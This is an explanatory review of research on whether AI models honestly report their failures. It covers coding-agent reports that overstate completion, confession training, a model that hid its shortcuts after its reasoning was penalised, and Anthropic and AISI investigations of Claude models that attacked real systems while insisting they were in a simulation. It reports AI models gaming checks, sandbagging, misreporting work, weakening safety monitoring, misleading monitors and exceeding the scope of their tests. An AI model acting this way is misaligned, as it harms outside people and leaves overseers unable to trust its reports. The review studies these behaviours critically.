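Outsiders with access to a model's activations did no better at this task. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading activations, including an activation oracle like the one Anthropic used on answer thrashing, but none improved its predictions over reading the transcript. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever the link between them. Opus could even guess the cause of answer thrashing, a memorised wrong answer, from a description of the behaviour.

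A guess about why a model failed still needs checking, whether it comes from that model or another one. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent propose causes, edit the prompt and rerun the model, for about one or two dollars per case. The source of the first explanation therefore matters less to anyone who can rerun the model. It matters more when a failure is hard to reproduce, as with a long session on a live system, or when no edit to the prompt would isolate the suspected cause.

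## Do models report their failures, and does training help?

A developer who gives a coding agent an hour's work rarely watches every step. They read the agent's final message to decide whether anything needs checking. If that message leaves out a failed test, the developer may never know to ask the agent to explain it.

An agent's final report is easier to check than its explanation of what caused a failure, because the software around the agent logs every command the agent runs. The agent doesn't write this log, so researchers can compare what it did with what it reported.

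### What final reports leave out

The largest such comparison covers 5,851 sessions recorded by real developers, most of them using Claude Code. In it, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, had a language model split each final report into separate claims. Fixed rules, or the model where the rules failed, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, such as editing a file or running a command. From this they calculated

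omission = 1 − (actions that some claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Omission averaged 0.906, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

That sounds worse than it is, because each claim could match only one action. A claim to have updated twelve files would count as one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, which could cover at most 7% of the actions even if the agent was candid. Most developers also don't want to read about every file that an agent opened. Reports were about equally thin whether or not the work was good. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more, so a thin report is little evidence of bad work.

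A better measure is whether readers miss things they would want to know. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 37 software tasks and generated 4,799 questions about what had happened, including which attempts had failed and which risks remained. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly in copies of their sessions. Another model answered 92.7% correctly after reading the full record, but only 52.0% when it saw only the user's instructions and the agents' reports. Even for 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, its accuracy was 34.8 points lower when it read only the reports.

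In one session, the agent noticed that some websites might crash if a user changed their password and then visited from another device, but it didn't convey this in its reports. Someone who read the full record could describe the problem, but a supervisor who relied on the reports had no reason to ask about it.

Much of the gap exists because the reports are short. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them without making them longer, readers' scores rose by only about eight points. Human annotators found that more of the missing information was mentioned too vaguely than was left out entirely. A supervisor could probably recover much of it by asking a few specific questions, such as what the agent had tried that didn't work.

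The agents' own answers were hardly better than those of a model that had read the same transcript, so here too their accounts added little information beyond what the transcript contained.

### Drifting back to the plan

Agents often announce a plan before they start, and they don't always follow it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the final report then describes the plan or the work. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

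drift = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

A part of the report "fits" another record if that record contains the same types of action in the same order. If an agent planned to edit a file and run the tests, but only read files, a report of edits and tests would fit the plan better than it would fit the log.

The median drift of reports towards the plan was zero, and drift was positive in 38.7% of the sessions that had all three records. But drift increased as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, and where they had departed most, the reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work they had done.

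Some of this trend comes from the measure itself. If an agent carried out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so drift can't be positive. That can't explain the positive scores at the other end of the trend, which barely weakened when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records. Still, comparing only six types of action is crude, and a report can list the wrong sequence of steps but be right that the bug is fixed.

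### The check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't conclude from these results that agents often make false claims about their work, because the part of their study that could have supported that conclusion failed a validation check.

The researchers had used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims that the fixed rules couldn't settle. Overall, this process classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. The researchers then judged 99 of the claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on only 56% of them. This agreement scores 0.185 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model classed 67% of the 99 claims as supported, compared with 36% for the human judge. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model classed the claim as supported and the human judge didn't.

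The true share of unsupported claims is therefore probably above 35.3%, but the study doesn't show how far above. The human judge's figures can't replace that estimate, because the researchers chose the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all claims. Leniency is less of a problem for the one-in-eleven result, because a lenient judge would match too many actions and make the reports look more complete than they were.

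Some cases are fairly clear. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another said it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into shared code, but the log contains no command that would have created one. An unsupported claim can still be true, since the tests, for example, might have passed if the agent had run them.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) learned more by having people judge a sample of 435 reports from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared each report with the record and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37%. "Unfaithful" covers both claims that the record contradicts and claims that go beyond what it establishes, so the 37% isn't a rate of falsehoods either. They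 also tested an automatic detector on these reports, and its error rates imply that about one in five of the claims was unfaithful.

The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In a typical case, the agent reported "Done" after it really did merge some changes, pass 225 tests and upload the result, but the task was unfinished because it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository. About 7% of the claims presented a guess about a cause as established. One agent blamed a single component for an audio program's silence, though it hadn't tested that component separately from the others. These percentages describe mistakes that users noticed, and subtler ones may have a different pattern.

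Challenging an agent's account can improve it by prompting the agent to recheck its work. One agent reported that it had fixed a missing database table, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only after the user objected did the agent reread its code and find that the code discarded every database command. The correction was useful because it came from further investigation rather than from recalling something the agent had been hiding.

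Errors in reports also tend to favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build other agents. The record contradicted nine of their reports, all of which claimed completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, vouched for a program although the final file differed from every version it had run. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few reports, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as about 13%, but a reader with limited time would do better to check claims of success first.

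Other models can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the record of the work before it and instructions based on the common errors. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the faithful ones, so it was roughly 39 times as likely to flag an unfaithful claim as a faithful one. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it was about 14 times as likely. The team that wrote the instructions also judged which claims were unfaithful, so the model might do less well by someone else's standards.

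### Good explanations after bad guesses

Agents that report a failure may also explain it. A frank, perceptive explanation can make a model seem more trustworthy, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that impression.

Lee had three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The writing styles were misleading clues to age. The 17-year-old wrote formally about the concept's "numerous interpretations", while the 45-year-old wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. Six models had to match the answers to the writers and state their confidence. In 603 of the sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the model what had led to its choices.

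DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. A form of the word "stereotype" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages Lee read, the word referred to the model's own reasoning. For example, its explanations described treating enthusiasm for sport and a slip in grammar as signs of youth. Yet when the models saw the answers with no information about where they came from, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy, at 23% (random guessing would have scored 33%), and the highest average confidence, at 88%.

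Error rates don't explain the difference. GPT-4o was right only 25% of the time but mentioned stereotypes in just 2 of its 114 explanations. Grok 4.5, which was right 35% of the time, mentioned them in 5 of 113. How much a model criticises itself seems to depend more on its habits of expression than on how badly it has done. DeepSeek V4 also opened 108 of its explanations by thanking the user.

DeepSeek V4's diagnosis may well be correct, since the weaker models mostly assigned the formal answer to an adult. But the model gave it after seeing the right ages, when any observer could have offered the same explanation. The model also had no chance to learn from the diagnosis, because every session started afresh. Lee suggests revealing the ages and then giving the model another attempt in the same conversation, which would test whether naming the stereotype helps the model avoid it.

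The study used only three test items, all on one topic and in English, which is its main limit. Its 1,081 sessions give a precise picture of how these models handle those three texts, but not of how often they misjudge writers in general. Lee counted a word stem, which doesn't separate self-criticism from other uses of the word, and had no human judges for comparison. The result is best taken as a counterexample, showing that a model can explain its errors fluently and still be the least reliable judge in the group.

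### Rewarding a confession separately

If models tend to overstate success, developers might train them to admit failure, but ordinary training can discourage such admissions. Developers score an answer on a mixture of correctness, helpfulness, style and safety, and a model that admits to a shortcut may lose points. Over many rounds, it can learn to make the answer look good instead.

In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a way round this problem, described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user as usual and receives the usual reward. A further message then asks it for a confession, a separate report on that answer. The model must list every instruction and objective the answer should have met, assess whether it met each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

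A second reward model scores the confession only for honesty, by checking whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps that reward and gets another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it stole.

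Barak and colleagues use an example to explain why they don't expect the model to try to fool the second reward model too. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of being accepted. Training will then favour the trick. In the confession, the model can either deny the trick, which might again work half the time, or show exactly how it was done. If the second reward model accepts the honest confession more than half the time, honesty earns more reward. An honest confession should also be easier, because the model doesn't have to solve the hard problem to describe how it cheated.

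OpenAI tested this by training a model with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught a smaller share of the failed answers. The model's confessions, scored by the same judge, became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

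The argument is strongest for faults the model can recognise. An admission shows the judge where to look, but a statement that nothing went wrong is about as hard to verify as the answer itself. A judge that overlooked a mistake in the answer may overlook it again in the confession. This fits OpenAI's results, in which almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confessions may therefore work better for a shortcut the model took knowingly than for an error it never noticed, such as deleting a folder it mistook for a duplicate.

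Training a model's self-reports can also change its behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar found, and separating the rewards doesn't rule this out. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids the problem by putting an "honest persona" into additional parameters that are switched off while the main model answers, so training the persona can't alter the main model's behaviour.

### What a confession is worth

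OpenAI's headline result was a "false negative" rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is the share of all cases in which the model broke an instruction and didn't confess, which is easy to mistake for the share of failures it didn't confess. If the model had misbehaved in only 10% of cases, for example, a rate of 4.4% would mean that it didn't confess 44% of its failures.

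The results for hallucination, in which a model states things it has made up, are more informative. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives these figures for five evaluations:

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations and missed about 7%. It also confessed in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. That gives

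likelihood ratio = (39.2 ÷ 42.1) ÷ (11 ÷ 53.2) ≈ 4.5

The percentages add up to only 95.3%. Depending on where the remaining cases belong, the ratio could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 4.9.

The model hallucinated in over 40% of cases in these tests, and 78% of its confessions were correct. Failures should be much rarer in ordinary use. If the model hallucinated in 5% of its answers and confessed at the same rates, only about 19% of its confessions would be correct. The lack of a confession would still be reassuring, since it would lower the chance of a hallucination from 5% to about 0.5%. A developer could use confessions to choose which answers to check, but shouldn't count each one as a failure.

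How often the model confessed also varied with the task. It confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the 12 evaluations. The average alone doesn't show whether the model usually admits a particular kind of failure.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues studied confessions again, using a somewhat improved version of the training. They had another model sort confessions from before and after training into five categories, ranging from a clear admission of failure to a claim of good behaviour. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, since even the untrained version rarely reported a failure in those cases. After bad behaviour, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

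On one test, the trained model seemed to do worse. It had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail deliberately. After training, it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. They matter for anyone investigating a failure, because a reader might conclude that the model had simply found the questions difficult.

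A confession may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, because the fixed format covers only whether the answer met its objectives. A chain of thought can reveal such problems by accident. In several tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues expect confessions to do better at revealing cheating, but hadn't yet made that comparison.

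They also point out that a model writing a confession can still use the activations from its original answer, and wonder whether this makes the confession more accurate than one about another model's answer, but they hadn't tested this either. Until someone does, the success of confession training is evidence that models can learn to report failures, but not that they do it by introspection, since a model could reread its answer, count the words and admit that the sentences were too short.

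### When admitting a shortcut costs the model

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident at Google that created the opposite incentive. A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also applied to its chain of thought, so the model could lose reward for mentioning a shortcut as well as for taking one.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, shows that words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the training run, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often it cheated, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times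 as common.

In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although both runs were small and neither produced a released model. Anyone who had monitored only the wording of the reasoning would have thought cheating was declining when it was increasing. Google cites this episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

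A model writes a chain of thought while working and a confession in reply to a question, but rewards influenced both. OpenAI's model gained reward by admitting shortcuts and admitted more of them, while Google's model lost reward by mentioning them and mentioned fewer. How openly a model writes about its failures therefore depends partly on what its training rewarded, which outsiders usually don't know. Similarly, training might shrink the flattering bias in models' predictions of their own behaviour without improving the behaviour.

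Two recent cases at OpenAI are harder to trace to any incentive. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Self-reports about actions are normally the easiest kind to check, but checking is harder when the action is weakening the monitoring itself. The false denial alone doesn't establish that the agent was lying, because an agent that had lost part of its transcript or misunderstood its own command could sincerely deny the same thing.

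The other case concerns omissions. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so in many of these cases the model must have had the information it left out. Xu and colleagues' agents could likewise answer questions about things their reports had never made clear.

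## What Claude said it believed while attacking real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was a simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that they believed this, but withdrew that conclusion six weeks later.

### One set of transcripts, two verdicts

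The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems and stopped after recognising that the organisation was real.

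In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It mainly blamed the set-up around the models, because the prompt had led them to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, regardless of what it believed.

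What needs fixing depends on what Claude believed. If it sincerely mistook real companies for practice targets, sealing off the tests should prevent most of the harm. But if it suspected the truth and carried on, or talked itself into a convenient conclusion, it might do the same in another task where nothing was misconfigured.

By August 31, Anthropic was describing "motivated reasoning" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but it had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the internet was real. It reversed its earlier account on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which found that the models read evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said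 it believed", and said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic mainly read the model's chain of thought. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that this was not okay. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Later, when security scanners installed its software, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

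The July report had already described this passage, so the new verdict didn't depend on discovering it. To find out whether the reasoning was an honest mistake, Anthropic's researchers gave separate instances of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the run, such as the output of a command, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning only three times, for about 1% of the results. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

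Even when the model took a position, it called the result real less than 2% of the time, so its silence doesn't explain this gap. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model in the run had read that it was in a simulation and the separate instances hadn't. Anthropic pointed out in July that security tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that a test has gone wrong.

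A misleading prompt can justify discounting a few signs that the internet is real, but not hundreds. Suppose the prompt left a careful reader only 5% sure that the internet was real, and each result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent results would raise the odds from 1:19 to 32:19, a probability of about 63%. Results like these aren't fully independent, because a very good simulation would get many details right at once. Still, a fair reader should have become less sure over time that it was a simulation. Repeating the test with the original prompt included would show how much of the gap is due to the prompt.

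The reasoning also misled a monitor that Anthropic tested, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for dangerous behaviour in transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it took the talk of a simulation as evidence that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, however, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model hadn't written about the harm it had done.

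### Interrupting with questions

A chain of thought may leave out things that a model would mention if asked. Anthropic therefore cut the transcripts off at various points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 chose its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of answers. That figure fell to around 15% by about action 250 of 1,881, and was close to zero when the model published the software.

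These admissions suggest that Mythos 5 could recognise the danger when it committed to the plan. But they almost disappeared after the software first replaced older parts of the session with a summary, then jumped to about 40% after the second summary. Such sudden changes don't necessarily mean the model had learned anything new.

Admissions of possible harm also rose, from 13% to 27%, when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. The company takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 held back its concerns when talking to people, though it notes that the effect isn't large. The offer of privacy may also have suggested that there was something to admit. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking both versions of the question in a test that really was sealed. If the private version increased admissions just as much there, it would be encouraging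 confessions in general rather than revealing a hidden belief.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers also asked it why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it then insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1% or 2% without any new evidence.

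Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. But the model might have had no settled estimate and made up a number each time. Even so, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate just when a higher one would have required it to stop. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

### Changing the evidence

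Anthropic tested Mythos 5's stated belief by resampling from two points before the model had caused any harm. At action 58 it was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to settle on its plan. The researchers made the results it saw look more real or more fake, then let it continue for five turns.

When signs of a real system were added at action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the test in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. At action 58, where it acted outside the test more often even without the edits, they made no significant difference to how often it did so. If belief in a simulation had allowed the model to continue, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

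When the researchers added a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. So it could act on the distinction between real and fake, but it carried on when it was unclear which applied, whereas a cautious agent would have stopped without needing to be certain that it would harm strangers.

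Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues what it has just been doing. This may explain part of the behavior more simply than a wish to believe in a simulation. In another experiment, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents. In the loops of answer thrashing, earlier slips may likewise have made the next one more likely.

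These replays have weaknesses. An edited result may look odd, and in the longer replays another Claude model had to invent the results of each action. Each replay also keeps everything the model had already done in the original run, so resampling can't show how the model would have behaved from the start.

For Opus 4.7, resampling supported the model's own account. When Anthropic asked during the attack whether the target was a real company, the model said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. If it was acting on both beliefs, more evidence that the company was real should not change its behaviour, but evidence that access was forbidden should. Adding evidence that the company had existed for years barely changed the share of runs in which the model touched the system, from 69% to 67%. A banner forbidding access cut that share to 23%, mostly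 harmless reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had very poor grounds for believing it had permission, but that belief does seem to have affected its actions.

Resampling also weakened the most hopeful finding in the July report. Anthropic had noted that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. The company warned against drawing conclusions from three cases but saw some reason for optimism. In September, it replayed the run from that moment for up to ten actions, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. The model might have stopped later, but its restraint was much less dependable than the single transcript had suggested.

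This model's statements did affect its behaviour. It backed off every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, 14% of the time when they used a neutral opening, and never when they used a statement that the internet was simulated. However, giving a model a conclusion to start from doesn't show that it would have reached that conclusion on its own. When the researchers reran the part of its reasoning where it had debated whether the situation was real, it concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

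### Looking for hidden doubts

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's activations for signs of information missing from what it wrote. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, none of which contained hedges such as "perhaps", activations associated with those words appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

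The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in words, much as an activation oracle does. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool described something as real, though nothing in the nearby text did. At one point, the model wrote about a "simulated internet" while the tool described the network as real.

The 19% figure is suggestive, but readers can't tell how unusual it is without knowing how often the tool produces the same description in a properly sealed test. The tool can also produce false descriptions. And a model that has just read a genuine web page may represent that page as genuine without having concluded that the whole internet is real.

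The evidence for rationalisation is even weaker. In 103 (about 4%) of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the tool repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these phrases may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

Anthropic asked the research model whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The tool found rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign of it in the comparison group, where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that group was only the 15 remaining answers, the difference means little, because at the same rate of about 5% there would be a roughly even chance of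 finding none in 15. Anthropic calls the interpretability evidence weak and treats it as meaningful mainly when both tools support the same conclusion.

### Agreeing with an accusation

When Anthropic asked the research model about bias in its reasoning, the model admitted at least some in every answer. It conceded the point fully in 60% of answers, and in 28% it also changed its mind and concluded that the environment was real. Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of answers about its own run. The research model might therefore seem to have had more insight into what it had done.

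But the question was leading. In the example that Anthropic published, the person tells the model that it has treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, then asks whether that is biased. The person had already described the fault, so the model didn't have to find it. A model inclined to agree with people could have conceded the point whether or not it was true.

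In this case, the accusation was probably fair. Separate instances of the research model judged 66% of the evidence from its deliberation to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% of the evidence in its original reasoning. The question also doesn't make every model admit bias, since Mythos 5 did so at a low rate. Anthropic put similar questions to nine models, using transcripts from all three incidents. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 admitted bias nearly every time, while Opus 4.8 did so about 37% of the time on the research model's transcript.

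This comparison is only a partial control, because Anthropic judged the reasoning biased or careless in all three incidents. It doesn't measure how often the models would admit a bias that wasn't there, which is essential for interpreting an admission, as it is with trained confessions. Researchers could estimate that rate by making the same accusation about transcripts in which the model had weighed the evidence fairly. They could also keep the original transcript and reverse the accusation, telling the model it had been too quick to believe the internet was real. If the research model conceded bias in a fifth of the fair transcripts, its confession would have a likelihood ratio of 5, but if it conceded in all of them, the ratio would be only 1.

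A neutral question, such as how the model had weighed the evidence, would test whether it could find the fault on its own. The model could still answer well without introspection, since Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 readily identified bias in other models' written reasoning.

Opus 4.7 also changed its answer under questioning. It usually claimed to have permission, but when the researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission didn't extend that far. That question was also leading, but Opus 4.7 could check its instructions for a specific grant of permission and find none. The research model was only asked to accept or reject a criticism of its own reasoning.

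### Trust in familiar methods

After describing the weaknesses of its methods, Anthropic wrote that in practice it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure about resampling and interpretability tools, whose results depend more on technical details and are more open to interpretation.

This view has some merit. Someone who has read thousands of transcripts will know that models overstate their success or change their answers under pressure, while a researcher using a new interpretability tool may not know how to recognise its mistakes. Written reasoning can also contain possibilities that no one had thought to test, such as Opus 4.7's idea that the real company had an arrangement with the organisers.

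But experience improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong, and researchers rarely learn what a model believed. In July, Anthropic's staff already had plenty of practice reading chains of thought, and they still took Claude's statements too literally. The methods Anthropic trusts most are also the ones that depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, and both were in doubt.

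Much of the strongest evidence in the September report comes from comparing conditions, such as evidence with and without its context, or runs with and without signs that the setting was real. Anthropic used language models to classify the answers, and says it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, including the resampling experiments, because a badly calibrated classifier distorts them less. A reliable result can still be hard to interpret, though. It would be sensible to use the model's words to form hypotheses and controlled comparisons to test them.

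### A second incident, investigated from outside

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July, though it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it targeted a software developer who had nothing to do with the test, and wrote about people like him as "personas" in the exercise. When AISI disclosed this on August 4, it was more cautious than Anthropic had been five days earlier. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

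AISI published its full investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in October. The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 had been working from and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the developer was real and outside the scope of the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated results, or asked it about the situation. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said, after about four clarifications, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when allowed to continue, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

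This is a clearer gap between what a model said and what it did than Anthropic found. It also seems to conflict with Anthropic's result that one unambiguous line always stopped the original plan. The difference may be due to where the warning appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had read, while AISI put its clarifications in a long summary of earlier work. Anthropic's reminders also lost much of their effect after a few turns.

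Järviniemi and colleagues also had better evidence that Mythos 5's answers changed without good reason. As the attack went on, it claimed more often that the developer was simulated. A separate model judged the new evidence in 25 of these runs and found that it counted against any link between the developer and the test in 18, was neutral in 6 and supported a link in only 1. Mythos 5's arguments were also often bad. In 90% of its answers about whether the developer was real, it cited a file written for AI coding assistants as evidence that he was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12% it cited the year 2026, the same mistake it had made in Anthropic's test.

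All of the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. AISI takes this as evidence of motivated reasoning, since a merely confused model should also make bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. That inference is reasonable, though people may find it easier to spot a bad argument for a false conclusion than for a true one. AISI also suggests that Mythos 5's alignment training, meant to make it act as its developers intended, worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. If so, its answers could be correct about the world and still be poor evidence of what guided its actions.

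Other models' statements also conflicted with their actions, but the result depended on what the researchers asked. Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked in circumstances where they said that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the conflict mostly disappeared for these three models but remained for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

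### Disagreement over the newer models

Anthropic and AISI broadly agree about Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why later models behaved better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. AISI found an even larger drop in its own set of 100 scenarios, where Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%.

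Anthropic thinks the newer models improved because of better training. It had removed some exercises that teach a model to accept failure from Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now regards this as a mistake. A version trained with more such exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. AISI notes that the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's experiment shows that training can reduce biased reasoning, but not how much of the improvement would remain if the models believed the situation was real.

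Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. This finding still covers only what the models stated, and the company warns that it can't be sure how far the result applies to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 said the same thing when it was wrong.

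### METR's investigation

An independent investigation might settle some of this. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement with the evaluator METR that gives it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks initially and can be extended. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic had already found a set that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after repeatedly trying to abandon an impossible task.

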